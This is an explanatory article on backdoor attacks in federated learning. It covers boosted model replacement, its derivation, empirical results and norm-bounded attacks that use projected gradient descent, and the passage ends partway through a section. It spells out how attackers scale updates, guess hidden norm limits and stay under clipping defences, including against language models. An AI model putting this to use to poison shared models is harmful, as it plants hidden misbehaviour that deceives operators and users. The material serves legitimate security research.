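# Unconstrained and norm-bounded boosted backdoor attacks in federated learning

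## What is a backdoor attack on federated learning?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its many owners. In a backdoor attack, one or more of those owners secretly train the shared model to give a wrong answer on inputs the attacker chooses, while it still performs well on its ordinary task. Because the shared model averages many owners' updates, the attacker often multiplies its own before sending it, which is called boosting. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) compared an unconstrained boosted attack, which ignores the size of the update, with a norm-bounded one, which keeps that size under a limit. In the paper's tests, a tight enough limit largely stopped the attack. Researchers have since disagreed about how broadly that result applies.

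McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) at Google proposed federated learning for phones in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. What people type and photograph on their phones is good training data but often too private to collect. Google has used federated learning for next-word prediction and emoji suggestions on Android, and Apple has used it for speech recognition in Siri. According to *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), hospitals have trained models together on medical records, and banks have done so on financial data to detect fraud.

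### One round of federated averaging

The participants are called clients, and a central server coordinates them. The server holds the current shared model, which is a long list of numbers called parameters. At the start of a round, it picks some clients at random and sends each a copy of the model. Each client trains its copy on its own data, usually for a few passes, and then subtracts the model it received from the trained model to get its update. The client sends the server this update and the number of training examples it has, but not the examples themselves. The server averages the updates, adds the average to the shared model and starts the next round.

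As a formula, the server computes

w(t+1) = w(t) + η · (Σ n_k Δ_k) / (Σ n_k)

where

- w(t) is the shared model at the start of round t, and w(t+1) the model at the end of it;
- k stands for a client, and both sums run over the clients that the server drew for round t;
- n_k is the number of training examples that client k holds;
- Δ_k is client k's update, its locally trained model minus w(t);
- η is the server learning rate, which sets how much of the average the server applies (all of it when η = 1).

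If three clients hold 100, 100 and 200 examples, their updates get weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Many backdoor experiments give every client the same weight instead. In *BackFed*, a benchmark of attacks and defences, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point out that equal weights stop a malicious client from gaining influence by exaggerating the size of its dataset. With equal weights, η = 1 and 100 clients in the round, the server adds one hundredth of each client's update to the shared model.

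Papers scale η differently. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) divide the sum of updates by the total number of clients, whereas the formula above, with equal weights, divides by the number in the round. In their image experiments, the server selects 10 of 100 clients per round, so their η of 1 corresponds to 0.1 here.

Experiments are also much smaller than the real systems they represent. Sun and colleagues sampled 30 clients per round from a total of 3,383. They note that a system running on real phones might have ten million or more clients, with 100 to 1,000 in each round.

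### Backdoors and their triggers

A backdoored model has two tasks. The main task is the one its operator built it for, such as sorting photographs into cars and birds. The backdoor task is the attacker's chosen misclassification. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' running example, the attacker wants the model to label green cars as birds but still label cars of other colours as cars. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a phone keyboard's model suggests the name of a particular restaurant after the phrase "my favorite restaurant is". Many people trust such suggestions, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that even one suggested word may change some users' opinion of a person or a brand.

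To produce such a model, the attacker trains on a mixture of backdoor examples and correctly labelled ordinary ones. For the green cars, Bagdasaryan and colleagues put 20 backdoor images into every batch of 64 and filled the rest with ordinary images, so that the model learned to misclassify green cars while still classifying other images correctly. They needed few green-car images, training on 27 of the 30 in CIFAR-10, the standard image collection they used.

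Both examples are semantic backdoors, which work on unmodified inputs because the trigger is already in the picture or sentence. With an artificial backdoor, the model misbehaves only when the input contains an added pattern, such as a white square in the corner of an image. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the terms "semantic" and "artificial"; Bagdasaryan and colleagues call an artificial backdoor a pixel-pattern backdoor.

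Semantic and added-pattern backdoors differ in who can trigger them. An honest user can trigger a semantic backdoor unknowingly, for example by photographing a green car. An added-pattern backdoor requires someone to alter the input while the model is in use, so the attacker normally needs access to that input. Bagdasaryan and colleagues imagine an attacker who wants cars to classify a certain advertisement as a stop sign. Without a backdoor, the attacker would have to alter hundreds of billboards, whereas a semantic backdoor works in every car that runs the model. Some backdoors fall between the two kinds. If the trigger is an unusual hat or pair of glasses that only the attacker owns, nobody edits the digital image, but the attacker still decides when to activate the backdoor.

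Bagdasaryan and colleagues consider semantic backdoors strictly more powerful than added patterns, because an attacker who can edit the input could fool a clean model without poisoning it. Added patterns are still common in experiments, and they are convenient because a researcher can stamp one on any test image. *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026), a survey of backdoors that several clients plant together, uses such patches in its own 875 training runs.

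Backdoor attacks are a kind of targeted attack, which changes the model's behaviour on a minority of inputs without changing it on the rest. (Some authors reserve "targeted" for attacks on particular samples and treat backdoors separately.) Untargeted attacks are meant to make the model worse overall. An operator who monitors overall accuracy will tend to notice an untargeted attack but not a backdoor, because the operator does not know which inputs to test. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) describes a continuum between targeted and untargeted attacks, with the example of an attacker who breaks the whole model by targeting a feature that happens to occur in every test example.

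In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) concluded that simple defences protect real deployments well, but they tested untargeted attacks rather than backdoors. A defence that preserves overall accuracy may still let in a backdoor, because a backdoor leaves overall accuracy intact.

### What the attacker controls

Bagdasaryan and colleagues assume an attacker with full control of one or a few clients, such as phones infected with its malware. The attacker chooses the training data on those clients and how to train on it, including the learning rate and number of passes. It can then edit the resulting parameters before sending them to the server, and it can change its approach from round to round. Since the server sends the shared model to every client it selects, the attacker can also inspect that model's parameters.

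The attacker does not control the server's rule for combining updates or the honest clients, which train as instructed on their own data. When the server picks clients at random, the attacker also cannot choose which rounds it joins, though it gets repeated chances if the model keeps training after deployment.

Studies differ on how much more power to give the attacker. Fenaux and colleagues let their attacker see every honest update before it submits its own, a deliberate worst case. Dao and colleagues let theirs control 10% of all clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues object to such large shares because the 25% that some papers assume would mean 250 million phones for Gboard, Google's keyboard with about a billion installations. This objection is weaker for a consortium of ten banks, where one malicious member is already 10% of the clients. For such groups, Shejwalkar and colleagues argue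 instead that contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software.

An attacker can use data poisoning or model poisoning. In data poisoning, it corrupts only the training examples, for instance by relabelling green cars as birds, and then computes its update with the prescribed training procedure. In model poisoning, it can send any update. This includes every update that data poisoning could produce, so a defence that held against every model-poisoning attack would also hold against data poisoning.

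Model poisoning can be much more effective than data poisoning. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, an attacker who controlled 1% of the clients and boosted their updates did as well as a data poisoner who controlled 20%. Boosted attacks count as model poisoning, but the attacker normally poisons its data too, so *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of poisoning attacks, classifies the best-known of them as "hybrid".

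Model poisoning is possible only where clients compute their own updates, which they no longer do in every system called federated learning. In the system that Daly and colleagues describe, which Google now uses to train models for Gboard, phones upload encrypted training data and the training runs on the server, inside hardware that lets outsiders verify which program processes the data. Daly and colleagues built it for privacy and do not discuss poisoning. A hijacked phone in such a system could presumably upload false examples but could not submit a boosted update, because phones submit no updates. Clients still compute their own updates in Google's older system and in any system that follows the original design.

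### Measuring success

Researchers judge a backdoor attack by two numbers. Main-task accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs the shared model gets right. Attack success rate, or backdoor accuracy, is the share of the attacker's target inputs the shared model labels as the attacker wants. When the attack relies on a pattern added to images, Lian and colleagues count only test images whose true label differs from the attacker's label. Otherwise, if the attacker's label were "bird", a bird image with the pattern would count as a success even when the model had simply labeled it correctly.

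The attacker needs both numbers to be high. A model that calls everything a bird has an attack success rate of 100% and is useless, and as Fenaux and colleagues observe, an operator who sees accuracy collapse will not deploy the model, so the attacker gains nothing. This failure happens in practice. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted a pixel pattern, they needed about 20,000 ordinary images in the attacker's training, because with fewer the model labelled most inputs as birds. Fenaux and colleagues write the attacker's aim as a sum to minimise:

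loss on ordinary examples + loss on backdoor examples

where the loss measures how far the model's outputs are from the labels, and the backdoor examples carry the labels that the attacker wants.

Backdoor accuracy and main-task accuracy are hard to interpret without baselines. Birds make up a tenth of CIFAR-10, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues treat 10% backdoor accuracy on the pixel pattern as no better than chance. The best models for their word-prediction task reach only about 20% main-task accuracy, so a result near 20% on that task does not indicate damage.

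Timing also matters because honest updates gradually weaken the backdoor once the attacker is absent. Success criteria differ, so the same results could count as a successful attack in one paper but not in another. Dao and colleagues report the average success rate over the last 30 rounds of the attack, the highest rate in any round, and the number of rounds for which the rate stays above 50% after the attack ends. Bagdasaryan and colleagues use a looser standard. They call an attack successful if the backdoor works well for at least one round, because they consider a security hole dangerous even if it closes later.

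### The size of an update

The usual measure of an update's size is its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Suppose a model has three parameters, the server sends out (1.0, 2.0, −0.5), and a client's training changes them to (1.3, 2.4, −0.5). The update is the difference, (0.3, 0.4, 0), and its norm is √(0.09 + 0.16 + 0) = 0.5. If the client multiplies the update by ten before sending it, it becomes (3, 4, 0), which has the same direction but a norm of 5. Sun and colleagues found that in most rounds 90% of honest updates had a norm below 2. A boosted update can therefore stand out by its norm alone, which is the reason for norm clipping, in which the server shrinks any update whose norm exceeds a set limit.

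The norm of an update does not depend on its direction. The update (0, 0, 0.5) also has norm 0.5, but it changes a parameter that the first client left unchanged. A limit on the norm therefore restricts how far one client can move the model in a round, but not in which direction.

Applying such a limit is simple when the server can see each update, but in many systems it cannot. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) presents a secure aggregation protocol for federated learning, which uses cryptography to hide each update from the server and reveal only the sum. In the protocol's basic form, each pair of clients agrees on random numbers that one adds to its update and the other subtracts, so each update looks like noise but the random numbers cancel in the sum. The server then cannot measure the length of one client's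 update, or trace a bad one to its sender, unless further cryptography makes clients prove that they kept within the limit.

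## Why does an attacker boost its update?

Averaging shrinks every client's contribution. In a round with 30 equally weighted clients and a server learning rate of 1, the server adds one thirtieth of each update to the shared model. If an attacker's training moves its copy of the model a distance of 0.6, the unboosted update moves the shared model in the direction the attacker wants, but only by 0.02, which is too little to matter. The attacker compensates by multiplying the update by 30 before sending it, so the shared model moves the full 0.6.

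### Dilution

Moving the shared model one thirtieth of the way to a backdoored model usually doesn't produce a working backdoor. A classifier gives each label a score and outputs the label with the highest one. Suppose the shared model scores a green car 5 for "car" and 1 for "bird", while the attacker's model scores it 1 for "car" and 7 for "bird". If the scores change in proportion to the parameters, which is only roughly true of a neural network, then moving one thirtieth of the way changes them to about 4.9 and 1.2, and the model still outputs "car". The output changes to "bird" only after the model has moved more than 40% of the way, the point at which both scores are 3.4.

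Twelve unboosted updates would cover that 40% if nothing else changed the model between them, but honest clients train it in every round and undo part of the progress. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call unboosted poisoning the naive approach. They report that averaging cancels most of the attacker's contribution, that the server has to select the attacker often, and that poisoning is very slow even then. In their tests, the naive approach also became much less effective as the number of clients per round grew, while the boosted attack did not depend on that number.

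The obstacle arises only when the server averages updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that the naive approach works immediately in an older form of distributed training, where the server applies each participant's update directly to the shared model.

Dilution also depends on the server learning rate. At a rate of 0.1, the update in the example above would move the shared model by 0.002 instead of 0.02. Dao and colleagues tested an unboosted attack at several rates and found that the model learned the backdoor faster at higher rates but also lost it faster once the attack stopped.

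If the server weights clients by the number of examples they report, an attacker can reduce the dilution of its update by overstating its count. With 29 honest clients that hold 100 examples each, an attacker that claims 2,900 gets half the total weight. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) gave every client the same number of examples for this reason.

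### Model replacement

The standard choice of boost factor makes the next shared model equal to the attacker's backdoored model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this model replacement. The derivation below uses the notation of Sun and colleagues, with a for the attacker and w* for its backdoored model.

1. The attacker receives the shared model w(t) and trains it into w*. An honest client would now send the difference, w* − w(t).
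2. The attacker multiplies that difference by the boost factor β and sends

   Δ_a = β (w* − w(t)), where β = (Σ n_k) / (η n_a)

3. When the server averages the updates, it multiplies the attacker's by η n_a / (Σ n_k), which is exactly 1/β. The boost and the dilution cancel, so the attacker contributes w* − w(t) in full.
4. The server adds this contribution and those of the honest clients to the old model:

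   w(t+1) = w(t) + (w* − w(t)) + η (Σ n_k Δ_k) / (Σ n_k)

   where the sum in the last numerator runs over the honest clients only. The two w(t) terms cancel, which leaves

   w(t+1) = w* + η (Σ n_k Δ_k) / (Σ n_k)

The new shared model is therefore the attacker's model, w*, plus the honest clients' updates, which averaging has diluted as usual. If those updates are small or point in different directions, they add little in total, and the shared model ends up close to w*.

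Suppose a model has a single parameter, currently 1.0, and the attacker wants it to be 1.6. The round has 30 equally weighted clients and η = 1, so β = 30. The attacker sends an update of 30 × 0.6 = 18. If the other 29 updates partly cancel and add up to 0.9, the server computes an average update of (18 + 0.9)/30 = 0.63, and the parameter becomes 1.63.

With equal client weights and a server learning rate of η = 1, the boost factor β equals the number of clients in the round. A lower η requires a larger β. In the image experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, each round had 10 clients and the server applied a tenth of their average update, so the attacker needed a boost factor of 10/0.1 = 100.

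### When the assumptions fail

The derivation omits the honest updates because the attacker cannot see them. To make the shared model exactly w*, the attacker would have to subtract their sum from the update it sends. Omitting them causes little error near convergence, when the shared model has already learned what the clients have in common. Each honest update then mostly reflects the peculiarities of one client's data, and these largely cancel in the sum.

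Early in training, honest clients' updates still point in the same direction. If each of the 29 honest clients in the one-parameter example sent +0.2, their updates would total 5.8 and the parameter would become 1.79 instead of 1.6. In a model with millions of parameters, a shift of that relative size can overwrite the parameters that encode the backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors planted in the first rounds tended to disappear quickly.

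The clients' data also affect how well the honest updates cancel. Wu and colleagues had every client take part in every round and found that the honest updates did not cancel during training. They replaced the full boost factor with one they tuned between 1 and the number of clients, and needed a higher value when the clients' data were more alike. This is likely because clients with similar data push the model in similar directions, so more of their combined update remains after averaging.

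The attacker must also know or guess β. Clients may not know how many others are in the round or what learning rate the server uses. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest that the attacker raise its boost factor each time it takes part and measure backdoor accuracy on the shared models it receives. A wrong guess changes how far the model moves, not the direction. If the correct factor is 30 and the attacker uses 15, the shared model moves halfway to w*. If it uses 60, the model moves twice as far as intended.

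Several attackers in the same round can overshoot even if each guesses the right boost factor. If three of them each send a fully boosted update towards the same w*, the shared model moves three times the intended distance. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) reports that several clients attempting full replacement at once very often caused exploding gradients, in which the training steps grow until the model can no longer learn. Dividing the boost factor by the number of malicious clients active in the round fixed this. Sun and colleagues likewise assume that attackers in the same round split one boosted update evenly, which requires them to know about each other.

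Finally, the attacker needs a w* that does the main task well, because everyone will be using a model close to w* after the attack. Sun and colleagues give their attacker ordinary training examples from the true distribution for this purpose, but note that a real attacker may find such data harder to get.

### The unconstrained boosted attack

Sun and colleagues use model replacement to define the unconstrained boosted attack. The attacker starts from w(t) and trains for a few passes on a mix of ordinary and backdoor examples, with no limit on how far the parameters move. It then multiplies the whole difference between the trained parameters and w(t) by β and sends the result, whatever its norm.

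If w* is 0.5 away from the shared model, an attacker in a round of 30 clients sends an update of norm 15, while most honest updates in Sun and colleagues' experiments had norms below 2. They use the unconstrained attack as a baseline because it shows what boosting can do when the server accepts any update.

An unconstrained attack has no cap on the norm of its update, but the attacker may still prefer a w* near the current model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues lowered the attacker's learning rate during training because they found this made the backdoor last longer.

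### One boosted update against data poisoning

Bagdasaryan and colleagues provided the first evidence that boosting works, testing it on images and text with a factor of 100 in both cases.

For images, they trained a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10. They divided the 50,000 training images unevenly among 100 clients, so each had more of some classes than others. The attacker tried to make the model label one of three kinds of picture as a bird: green cars, cars with racing stripes, or cars in front of a striped wall. Only the attacker had such pictures. The attacker trained for six passes over its data at a learning rate that started at 0.05, while honest clients trained for two passes at 0.1.

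The text experiment trained a model to predict the next word in Reddit posts. Each of 83,293 users was a client, with 247 posts on average, and the server drew 100 clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to complete a chosen phrase with a chosen word, such as "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". It replaced the end of ordinary text sequences with the complete trigger sentence and trained the model to predict only the last word, so the model changed little apart from the backdoor.

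In the single-shot test, the server selected one attacker in one round. Backdoor accuracy immediately rose to almost 100% on both tasks, then declined over the following rounds, faster for some backdoors than for others. Main-task accuracy did not fall. An attacker that poisoned its data in the same way but did not boost its update failed to plant the backdoor. The boosted attack also succeeded when the backdoor was a pattern of pixels added to the image, while data poisoning alone left backdoor accuracy at the 10% expected by chance.

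The image result comes from a narrow test of three pictures per backdoor. The team kept these pictures out of the attacker's training and measured accuracy on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of them. This shows that the backdoor carries over to pictures the attacker did not train on, but three photographs are a small sample of green cars.

A single boosted update can carry more than one backdoor. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on ten trigger sentences at once, and after one round the shared model had at least 90% accuracy on each. Main-task accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, but including more backdoors increased the update's norm.

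The team then gave the attacker a fixed share of all clients, had the server select clients at random, and averaged backdoor accuracy over 100 rounds. The table shows the shares that gave similar results with and without boosting. The numbers of attackers per round follow from the shares.

| Task | With boosting | Data poisoning only |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 of 100 clients per round | 1% of clients (1 client, in one round out of ten on average) | 20% of clients (20 clients, two per round on average) |
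| Reddit, 100 of 83,293 clients per round | 0.01% of clients (about 8, in one round out of a hundred on average) | 2.5% of clients (about 2,080, between two and three per round on average) |

On the Reddit task, both shares gave a mean backdoor accuracy of about 50%. With eight attackers among 83,293 clients, the server would draw about one of them over the 100 rounds. One or two boosted updates therefore achieved about the same backdoor accuracy as a steady supply of poisoned ones.

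The paper gives two figures for the share of clients an attacker would need for data poisoning on this task. The figure is 0.5% (400 of 80,000) in the introduction and 2.5% in the section that reports the experiment. The table uses 2.5% because it comes with the experiment. Even by the lower figure, boosting reduced the number of clients needed by a factor of 50.

Dao and colleagues later tested model replacement on two language tasks in a setting more favourable to the attacker, with 10% of clients malicious and attacks over 200 rounds. They used an LSTM, an older type of network for text, trained on Reddit posts, and ALBERT, a small transformer that classified tweets as positive or negative. They trained both models to near convergence, over thousands of rounds, before the attack began. The attack success rate stayed above 95% throughout the attack and for another 200 rounds after it. Even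 in this setting, boosting had a side effect, as ALBERT's main-task accuracy fell by more than three percentage points when the attack started and then recovered.

### Smaller and larger factors

Bagdasaryan and colleagues also varied the boost factor on the Reddit task, where fully replacing the shared model required a factor of 100. At that factor, the next shared model had 100% backdoor accuracy. Smaller factors still gave high backdoor accuracy, and larger ones did not break the model's performance on its main task.

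The green-car example suggests that a smaller factor can be enough, because the attacker only needs the wrong label to get the highest score. The derivation uses full replacement as a convenient target, but in the example the answer flipped after the model had moved 40% of the way to w*. A factor of 12 would achieve this in a round of 30. The threshold will differ between backdoors.

An attacker may prefer a smaller factor because it reduces the norm of the update in proportion, which makes the update less conspicuous. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also found that the attacker's submitted model was more accurate on the main task when the factor was smaller, which matters if the server tests each client's model before accepting it.

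The tolerance for large factors is harder to explain and may not hold in other settings. Beyond 100, the shared model moves past w* to parameters that the attacker never trained or tested. In the Reddit experiment, the attacker had trained for one trigger sentence and changed little else, so overshooting probably affected few other predictions. An attacker whose training changes much of the model can overshoot w* by less, as the exploding gradients show.

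### Boosting a single misclassified image

Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, studied boosting at about the same time, but their attacker had a simpler goal, which was to make the shared model label one particular image of a sandal as a sneaker. They used Fashion-MNIST, which has 70,000 small greyscale images of clothes and shoes, 60,000 of them for training. Most experiments had ten clients with similar data, one of them malicious, and all ten took part in every round.

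The attacker first trained only on the sandal with its false label. It then multiplied the update by 1/α, where α is its weight in the average. This factor, which equals β when the server learning rate is 1, was 10 here. The shared model assigned the false label with 63% confidence in the second round, 93% in the third and 99% in the fourth. It later reached good accuracy on ordinary images.

When the attacker changed the labels of ten images instead of one, the model's overall accuracy fell. On a second dataset, where the model predicts from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, the attack lowered main-task accuracy from 84.8% to about 80%.

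One experiment tested whether the attacker could do without boosting. The malicious client added up to 1,000 copies of the sandal, labelled as a sneaker, to its training data, in some runs with a little random noise added to each copy. It then trained normally and sent its update unboosted. The shared model did not learn the false label, although about 50 poisoned examples can be enough when a single party trains the model on all the data. The client had only about 6,000 images of its own, so 1,000 copies was a large addition, and a lack of poisoned data does not explain the failure. The other nine clients had ordinary sandals with the correct label, and their updates made up nine tenths of the average.

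Bhagoji and colleagues also tried to improve on the assumption that honest updates cancel. Their attacker estimated the honest clients' combined effect from the previous round and assumed it would be the same again. When the attacker started training from where the honest clients would probably take the model, confidence in the false label was 82% instead of 63% in the second round, and 98% instead of 93% in the third. Subtracting the estimate from the finished update, as the exact formula requires, made the attack less successful and interfered with the shared model's convergence.

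### Why not let the optimiser find the scale?

Bhagoji and colleagues use the term explicit boosting for multiplying the finished update. In principle, the attacker could skip this step. It knows the server will multiply its update by α, so it can search directly for an update δ that makes the model w(t) + αδ give the sandal the false label. Training would then find a suitably large δ by itself. They call this implicit boosting.

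Implicit boosting was much less effective. The attacker achieved its goal in only 4 of 10 rounds, and its training took about 2,000 steps per round, four times as long as an honest client's. Bhagoji and colleagues point out that a server may drop a client that is always late.

The chain rule shows where the time goes. Training adjusts δ in proportion to the gradient of the loss, the direction and rate at which the loss changes. The gradient with respect to δ is α times the gradient with respect to the model's parameters:

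∇_δ L = α ∇_w L

With ten clients, each plain gradient step on δ is therefore a tenth as long as an ordinary step on the model. The server then multiplies δ by a tenth, so the step moves the shared model only a hundredth as far. Some optimisers correct for small gradients, so their steps would shrink less. With explicit boosting, the attacker trains at normal speed and then multiplies the finished update once to offset the server's averaging.

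### Boosting the whole update or only part of it

The two teams' attacks differ in what they boost. In model replacement, the attacker trains on ordinary and backdoor examples together and boosts the whole update. Bhagoji and colleagues boost only the part of the update that serves the attack. In one version of their method, the attacker takes a step towards the false label in every pass and multiplies it by the boost factor, then takes several ordinary steps on its honest data without boosting them.

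Bhagoji and colleagues argue that boosting the whole update is ineffective before the model has converged. They also observed that boosting an update from poisoned data harmed the shared model's performance, which they attribute to boosting the ordinary part of the update as well. Their explanation fits the derivation. Full replacement substitutes one client's model for the average of many, which does more harm early in training than near convergence because the early average is usually much better than what a single client can learn from its own data.

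Bagdasaryan and colleagues reply that boosting only the malicious part of the update produces a backdoor that does not last. They say this method amounts to a higher learning rate on the backdoor examples and causes catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses one task while it trains on another, so the attacker would have to take part in every round. They think the attacker should train more slowly on the backdoor. They add that the method changes the label of one arbitrary image instead of a whole category such as green cars, and that it does not converge on large networks.

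Each side's results lend some support to the other. Bagdasaryan and colleagues managed to plant backdoors in early rounds, but these faded quickly, which agrees with the criticism that replacement suits converged models. When Bhagoji and colleagues increased the number of clients to 100 and selected ten per round, the model did not give the false label after some rounds with only honest clients, as their critics would predict.

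The teams used different models, data and targets, so the comparison is not a fair test of either method. A single sandal that looks like many correctly labelled sandals is probably harder to keep misclassified than a striped wall that no honest client has in its data. If the attacker expects to be selected only once, when the model is already in use, the evidence favours boosting the whole update. An attacker present in every round from the start can boost only the malicious part and do less damage to the main task. Sun and colleagues followed the first approach and boosted the whole update in their unconstrained attack.

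### When boosting adds little

Boosting compensates for a small share of the average, so it should matter less when the attackers' share is large. If attackers who all aim for the same w* hold a share s of the weight and each boosts by a factor b, they move the shared model η·s·b of the way to w*. When η = 1, one unboosted attacker among 30 participants covers about 3% of the distance. Fifteen unboosted attackers of the 30 cover 50%, which would be enough to flip the label in the green-car example.

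One experiment seems to contradict the case for boosting. In *Curse or Redemption?* (2021), Zawad, Ali and colleagues studied backdoors when clients hold very different kinds of data. When they scaled the malicious clients' contributions by 5 and by 10, the attack success rate rose only slightly and main-task accuracy fell. In their main experiments, half of the clients in each round were malicious. If the scaling test used the same share, a factor of 2 would already have given full replacement, and factors of 5 and 10 would have moved the model 2.5 and 5 times the distance to w*. That probably explains the result, because the attackers would have had little dilution left to overcome and the extra scaling would mainly have damaged the model. Zawad and colleagues concluded instead that their findings about unscaled attacks also apply to model replacement.

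An attacker can also make up for a small share by taking part in many rounds. In Dao and colleagues' benchmark, 10% of clients were malicious and attacked without boosting whenever the server selected them, over 300 rounds. With a fixed pattern added to the images, their average success rate was 58.2% on CIFAR-10 and 65.2% on handwritten characters, whereas Bhagoji and colleagues saw complete failure with the same share of malicious clients. The backdoors differ, though. Honest clients have no images with the added pattern, so their training does not directly teach the model to ignore it.

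The same benchmark includes a boosted attack in a single round, with success rates of 99.4% and 87.6% on the two tasks. Boosting may not explain the difference, because all the malicious clients took part in that round. On CIFAR-10 there were ten malicious clients, and a normal round has ten clients in total. If the round kept its usual size, there were no honest updates to dilute the attack, so it didn't need boosting.

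A better trigger can help an attacker more than a larger update. Some attackers compute a trigger pattern that exploits the current shared model, instead of using a fixed patch. Dao and colleagues tested two such methods on CIFAR-10 without boosting, and the methods reached success rates of 96.9% and 100%. One of the patterns fooled the model up to 60% of the time before the attacker had poisoned anything, so the update had less to add to the success rate.

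Boosting can make an attack less effective when the server has defences. Zhang and colleagues compared plain data poisoning with model replacement, averaging the results over the 17 defences in their benchmark. Every client took part in every round. On CIFAR-10, data poisoning had a success rate of 74.2% and left main-task accuracy at 69.7%, compared with 57.3% and 63.4% for model replacement. On MNIST, the gap in success rate was similar and the gap in accuracy was wider. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to tuning. The attacker must adapt several model replacement settings to each task, and a bad choice can weaken the backdoor or make training fail. The averages do not isolate the effect of boosting, because many of the defences target unusual updates and this version of model replacement also includes a penalty meant to avoid detection.

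Some servers do not average updates, which removes the original reason to boost. Under a rule called Krum, the server adopts the single update closest to its neighbours and discards the rest. The chosen update is not diluted, and a heavily boosted update is unlikely to be chosen because it lies far from the others. Bhagoji and colleagues used a boost factor of only 2 against Krum with ten clients per round, and the server chose the malicious update in 26 of 40 rounds. Another rule takes the median of the clients' values for each parameter. An extreme value then has no more influence than one just above the middle, so the team did not boost. The shared model still gave the false label with almost 90% confidence in 11 of 14 rounds.

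Despite those results, Krum can still limit an unboosted attack. In Dao and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, it held the repeated fixed-pattern attack to a 5.1% success rate, compared with 58.2% under plain averaging. The median's rate was about the same as plain averaging's, at 59.5%.

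## How does the norm-bounded attack work?

Boosting increases an update's norm, so a server can resist boosted attacks by limiting the norm of each update before averaging. In a norm-bounded attack, the attacker looks for the best backdoor it can plant within that limit. The limit restricts how far one attacker can move the shared model in a round, so boosting helps the attacker much less than it would without the limit.

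### Clipping and rejecting long updates

The server chooses a norm bound, M. In norm clipping, it replaces every update Δ with

Δ / max(1, ‖Δ‖/M)

where ‖Δ‖ is the L2 norm of the update. If the norm is M or less, the divisor is 1 and nothing changes. If the norm is greater, the division reduces it to exactly M and keeps the direction. With M = 3, an update of norm 1.5 passes unchanged, while the server divides an update of norm 60 by 20. It then averages the results as usual. The server never has to decide which clients are malicious.

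Alternatively, the server could ignore any update whose norm exceeds M. An honest client with a longer update would then lose its whole contribution instead of part of it. Sun and colleagues treat the two rules as equivalent for an attacker who knows M. Under either rule, such an attacker can contribute any update of norm up to M but nothing longer. It gains nothing by exceeding M, because a server that rejects would ignore the update, and a server that clips would only shorten it as the attacker could have done itself.

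If an attacker misjudges the limit and sends an overlong update, the update still has some effect if the server clips it but none if the server rejects it. Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues (2026), in *PVBRF-ID*, combined both rules in a system that trains an intrusion detector across ten simulated oilfield sites, two of them malicious. Their servers computed a reference update on a small trusted dataset and rejected any update more than 3.5 times as long as the reference. In some runs, the servers also clipped accepted updates to the reference's length. Attackers in those runs had a success rate of 99.3% when they did not boost their updates, but only 4.8% when they tripled them. The servers probably rejected many of the tripled updates, because a tripled update that was accepted and clipped should have about as much effect as an unboosted one.

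An attacker can often find out the bound M. In the training method that Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested, the server sends M to every client. If the server keeps it secret, they suggest that the attacker have one of its clients send longer and longer updates until the server bans it. The attacker could also train several models to estimate how long honest updates usually are. Since the server has to accept most honest updates, M is probably near the top of their usual range. Sun and colleagues mention that a server could make M harder to guess by choosing it at random, but they give their attacker the exact value to test the defence against a strong opponent.

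### Training inside the limit

The attacker still wants to replace the shared model with a backdoored model it has trained. To do this, it must multiply its update by β, and the norm of the boosted update must not exceed M, so the norm before boosting can be at most M/β. Sun and colleagues define the norm-bounded attack as follows.

1. Starting from the shared model w(t), the attacker trains for a few passes on backdoor and ordinary examples, as in the unconstrained attack. Call the result w.
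2. If w is more than M/β away from w(t), the attacker moves it back along a straight line until the distance is exactly M/β:

   w ← w(t) + (M/β) · (w − w(t)) / ‖w − w(t)‖

3. The attacker resumes training from this new w and repeats both steps several times, ending with a projection.
4. It multiplies the remaining difference by β and sends β(w − w(t)), which has a norm of at most β · M/β = M.

The second step, called projection, moves w to the nearest point in the ball of models within M/β of w(t) in parameter space. Alternating training with projection is called projected gradient descent (PGD).

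Suppose M = 3 and β = 30, so the radius of the ball is 0.1. If training changes three parameters by (0.3, 0.4, 0), the distance is 0.5, and the projection divides the change by five to give (0.06, 0.08, 0). If the attacker stopped there, it would boost this to (1.8, 2.4, 0), which has a norm of exactly 3, so the server would accept the update without clipping it.

Sun and colleagues tested bounds (M) of 3, 5 and 10 with 30 clients per round, which gave radii of 0.1, 0.17 and 0.33. An honest client can move its model a distance of M from the shared model before the server clips its update, but this attacker can move only a thirtieth as far.

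Researchers differ on how often to project. Sun and colleagues project after each stretch of ordinary training. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) describes a version that projects after every iteration. In the CIFAR-10 experiments in *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020), projecting once every ten training steps worked better than projecting at every step. Less frequent projection may help because training can pass through models outside the ball on the way to a better one inside it.

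### The most that one attacker can do

When the server averages the updates, it divides the attacker's by β. The attacker's contribution to the shared model therefore has the norm

‖Δ_a‖ / β ≤ M/β

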